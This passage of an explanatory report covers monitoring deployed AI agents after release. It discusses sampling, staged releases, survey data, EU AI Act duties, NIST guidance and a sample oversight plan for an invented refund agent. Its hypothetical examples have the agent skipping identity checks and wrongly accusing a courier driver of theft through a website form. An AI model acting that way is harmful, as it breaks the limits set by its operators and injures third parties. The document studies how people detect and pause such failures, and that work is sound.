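| User corrections and complaints | Failures that no criterion mentions | Customers who leave without complaining |
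| Handovers to employees | Requests the agent can't settle | Requests it settles wrongly |
| Staged release | Serious faults, before most customers meet them | Small or slow declines |
| Live comparison of versions | Which version does better on the same requests | Declines that affect both versions |

Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check three times in a month. The retailer grades 100 of about 333 conversations a day, so each breach has a 30% chance of being in the sample. The graders have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the breaches, while a program that checks every trace would find all three.

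In a staged release, a company gives a new version of its agent to a small share of customers first. The retailer could send 5% of its 10,000 monthly requests to the new version and grade every conversation. If the new version failed 12% of the time instead of 8%, the retailer would have about an 85% chance of detecting the difference within a month. If it failed 9% of the time, the chance would be less than 20%.

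A live comparison randomly assigns customers to two versions running at the same time. A rush of difficult requests then affects both versions equally, so it can't make the new one look worse. Datadog, a monitoring software vendor, offers a tool for running such comparisons on real customer traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). This is the vendor's own description, and it doesn't establish how small a decline the tool can detect. To catch several small declines in a row, the retailer could also keep a few customers on the original version for as long as its model is available.

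User feedback is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Rao and colleagues describe US government workshops in which one participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A survey of the refund agent's customers would therefore exaggerate the failure rate, though a steady rise in complaints could still be informative.

Practitioners discuss slow and silent failures. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) reports on a webinar whose speakers warned about drift in deployed agents and recommended evaluating models continuously. These are experienced people's opinions and don't show how many companies follow the advice.

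### How far companies rely on automated checks

The news site VentureBeat surveyed companies in July and August 2026 about whether they let AI agents change live systems based on automated evaluation alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a sharp fall in the share that do or plan to within a year.

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
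| Allow such changes without human review, or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |

The first three rows cover only organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, about 118 of the 140 respondents did, so the 56% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The 56% combines the 32% who already allow some unreviewed changes, for particular low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who are working towards allowing them. The question was about changes to code and systems, so a company could forbid these and still let its agent pay refunds unsupervised.

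If July's group was about as large as August's, the fall is bigger than chance would usually produce between two random samples. But the samples weren't random, because each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on purchases, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the fall also appears among these decision-makers, and concludes that the shift is meaningful. However, the last row of the table shows the use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubling in a month, which is unlikely, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that companies changed their minds over the summer.

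In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported that, within the previous 12 months, at least one agent or language model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. A company with fifty agents is more likely to have had such a case than a company with one, so the figure isn't a failure rate, but it does support monitoring agents after release.

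### Single actions that a chart would miss

Grading a daily sample of conversations can miss a failure that happens only once. Suppose the retailer gives the refund agent a web browser so that it can track parcels. In one conversation about a missing parcel, the agent fills in a form on the courier's website and wrongly accuses a driver of theft. If that conversation isn't in the day's sample, the retailer may not find out until the courier gets in touch two months later.

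The retailer would have detected the accusation late, but the agent may not have drifted. Control charts would not help much, because they detect changes in a rate and the accusation is a single action. A better safeguard is a rule that flags or blocks a certain kind of action, such as submitting a form to an outside website. The retailer can also use software to hold any action not included in the agreed scenario until an employee approves it.

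### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main monitoring duties on high-risk systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that the rules for AI systems apply to them.

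The invented refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The retailer would have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, but the Act wouldn't require it to monitor the agent for decline. The railway operator's hypothetical system for ranking job applicants would probably count as high-risk, because it is used in employment.

The Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the railway buys its ranking system, the vendor is the provider and the railway is the deployer. If the railway develops the system itself and uses it under its own name, it has both sets of duties.

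The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out the provider's duties, and its *Article 26* sets out most of the deployer's.

| | Provider, Article 72 | Deployer, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Monitor operation on the basis of the provider's instructions |
| Purpose | Check that the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems | Notice risks and serious incidents, and inform the provider |
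| Documents | A written monitoring plan, kept with the technical documentation | Automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| People | Not specified | Overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need |

Article 72 requires a provider to check compliance continuously for as long as the system is in use, which implicitly covers gradual change. But the monitoring need only be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article sets no metric, alarm threshold or testing interval, and it doesn't require a comparison with behaviour at release. A provider that compared each month only with the month before could therefore miss a slow decline and still argue that it had followed its monitoring plan.

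The deployer depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If they don't mention drift, the railway has to decide for itself what to measure. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it, broadly one to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. The Act doesn't specify how much worse a ranking must become before these duties apply.

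These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to an annotated copy of *Article 26*.

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment didn't postpone the chapter it belongs to. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed. In slides that appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that other duties concerning high-risk systems may therefore formally apply before anyone is subject to them. The slides discuss a proposal that later changed, and the example they give is Article 86, but the same reasoning should hold for Article 72. Providers would then have to comply from 2 December 2027 at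 the earliest. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, which would leave providers three months to use them.

Under the amended Act, a system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An older agent that slowly gets worse without being redesigned might therefore remain outside those rules. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

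### Guidance from NIST and for medical devices

In the United States, a report by Rao and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) documents problems but sets no requirements. It mentions a separate White House memorandum that covers continuous monitoring by federal agencies. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and heard from about 200 outside experts and from staff of more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six kinds. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to the invented refund agent.

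| Kind of monitoring | Question | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of graded conversations that fail |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Slow replies and failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for the people who use it? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | False claims that exploit a gap in the rules |
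| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Identity checks and recorded reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Whether some groups of customers are refused more often |

The report treats gradual decline as an unsolved problem. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and they wanted agreed baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. They also found it unclear what to do once monitoring had detected an anomaly. Reliable labels for checking an agent's work often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. The deployer has to choose the measurements, the thresholds and the response.

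Makers of medical devices have more experience with such plans. *MDCG 2025-10*, a summary by the Portuguese institute IPN, describes EU guidance from December 2025. Under this guidance, a plan should name its data sources, define its methods and include proactive data collection, rather than just waiting for complaints. The findings then feed back into the device's design, risk management and labelling. The guidance covers medical devices in general and isn't specific to AI, but Article 72 allows makers of AI systems in many regulated products to add the article's requirements to an existing plan if the level of protection is equivalent.

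### What a monitoring plan has to settle

The AI Act doesn't require the retailer to have a plan, but without one it will have to work out on the day of the alarm who is in charge. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It asks for a named reviewer with the power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a way to escalate the problem and a record of what happened. The plan for the invented refund agent might look like this.

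| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who sees alerts? | The support manager on duty, with a named deputy. Identity breaches also go to compliance |
| How soon must they respond? | Within an hour for an identity breach, and by the next working day for a rise in failures |
| Who may pause the agent? | Either the support manager or compliance, without asking anyone else |
| What happens to customers meanwhile? | The agent collects details, and employees make the decisions |
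| What evidence is kept? | Traces, grades, alerts, decisions, and the versions of the model, instructions, tools, criteria and judge |
| When do the four groups meet? | Every three months, and within a week of a confirmed decline from the level at release |

Response time matters as much as the statistics. If the failure rate jumps from 8% to 12%, the agent produces about 13 extra failures a day, and the CUSUM chart takes an average of 5.4 days to raise an alarm. If somebody reads the alerts only on Monday mornings, this adds an average of 3.5 days, or about 47 extra failures.

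The power to pause the agent is of little use without enough employees to take over its work. With 333 requests a day, and assuming that one employee can settle 50, a full pause would take up about seven employees. A manager who doesn't have them will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. The retailer can prepare smaller steps, such as lowering the £100 limit or sending only requests about electrical goods to employees. It should also rehearse a pause, because an untested switch may not work.

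Deployers of high-risk systems must usually keep logs for at least six months, but six months of logs can't show how an agent has declined over a year. The retailer therefore needs to keep a sample of conversations from the agent's release for longer, as far as privacy law allows. It should also record false alarms, since a run of them may mean that a threshold is too low or that the baseline was wrong.

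At regular meetings, the four groups can notice changes that no chart shows, such as a new supplier whose delivery dates are unreliable. After an alarm, they can meet to decide whether to repair the agent, recalibrate the judge or reopen the agreement.

### Privacy, cost and access

Traces contain names, addresses and sometimes the reason a customer no longer wants a product. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of an agent's actions can help identify its user, so removing the names may not be enough. Summaries by topic protect customers better but omit details that graders need. For example, a summary could show that identity complaints had doubled, but not that the agent had opened the wrong Maria Gonzalez's record.

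Human grading is expensive because it takes so much staff time. If one conversation takes five minutes to grade, 100 a day take more than eight hours. That is a full-time job, not counting the time needed to regrade old conversations or investigate alerts. Long agent tasks take longer to grade. Participants in the NIST workshops expected some organisations to avoid monitoring because of its cost, and others to struggle to hire people who know what to look for.

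The retailer can't inspect the model provider's servers, and the provider doesn't learn whether a refund was correct. Traces might help the provider find a fault, but the retailer may not be allowed to share them without its customers' consent. Even under Article 72, the data that a provider analyses "may be provided by deployers", so the provider isn't guaranteed to get them. The retailer therefore has to settle in its contract what each company will provide, including advance notice of model changes, continued access to the old version during a comparison, and a named contact who will answer when the probe raises an alert.
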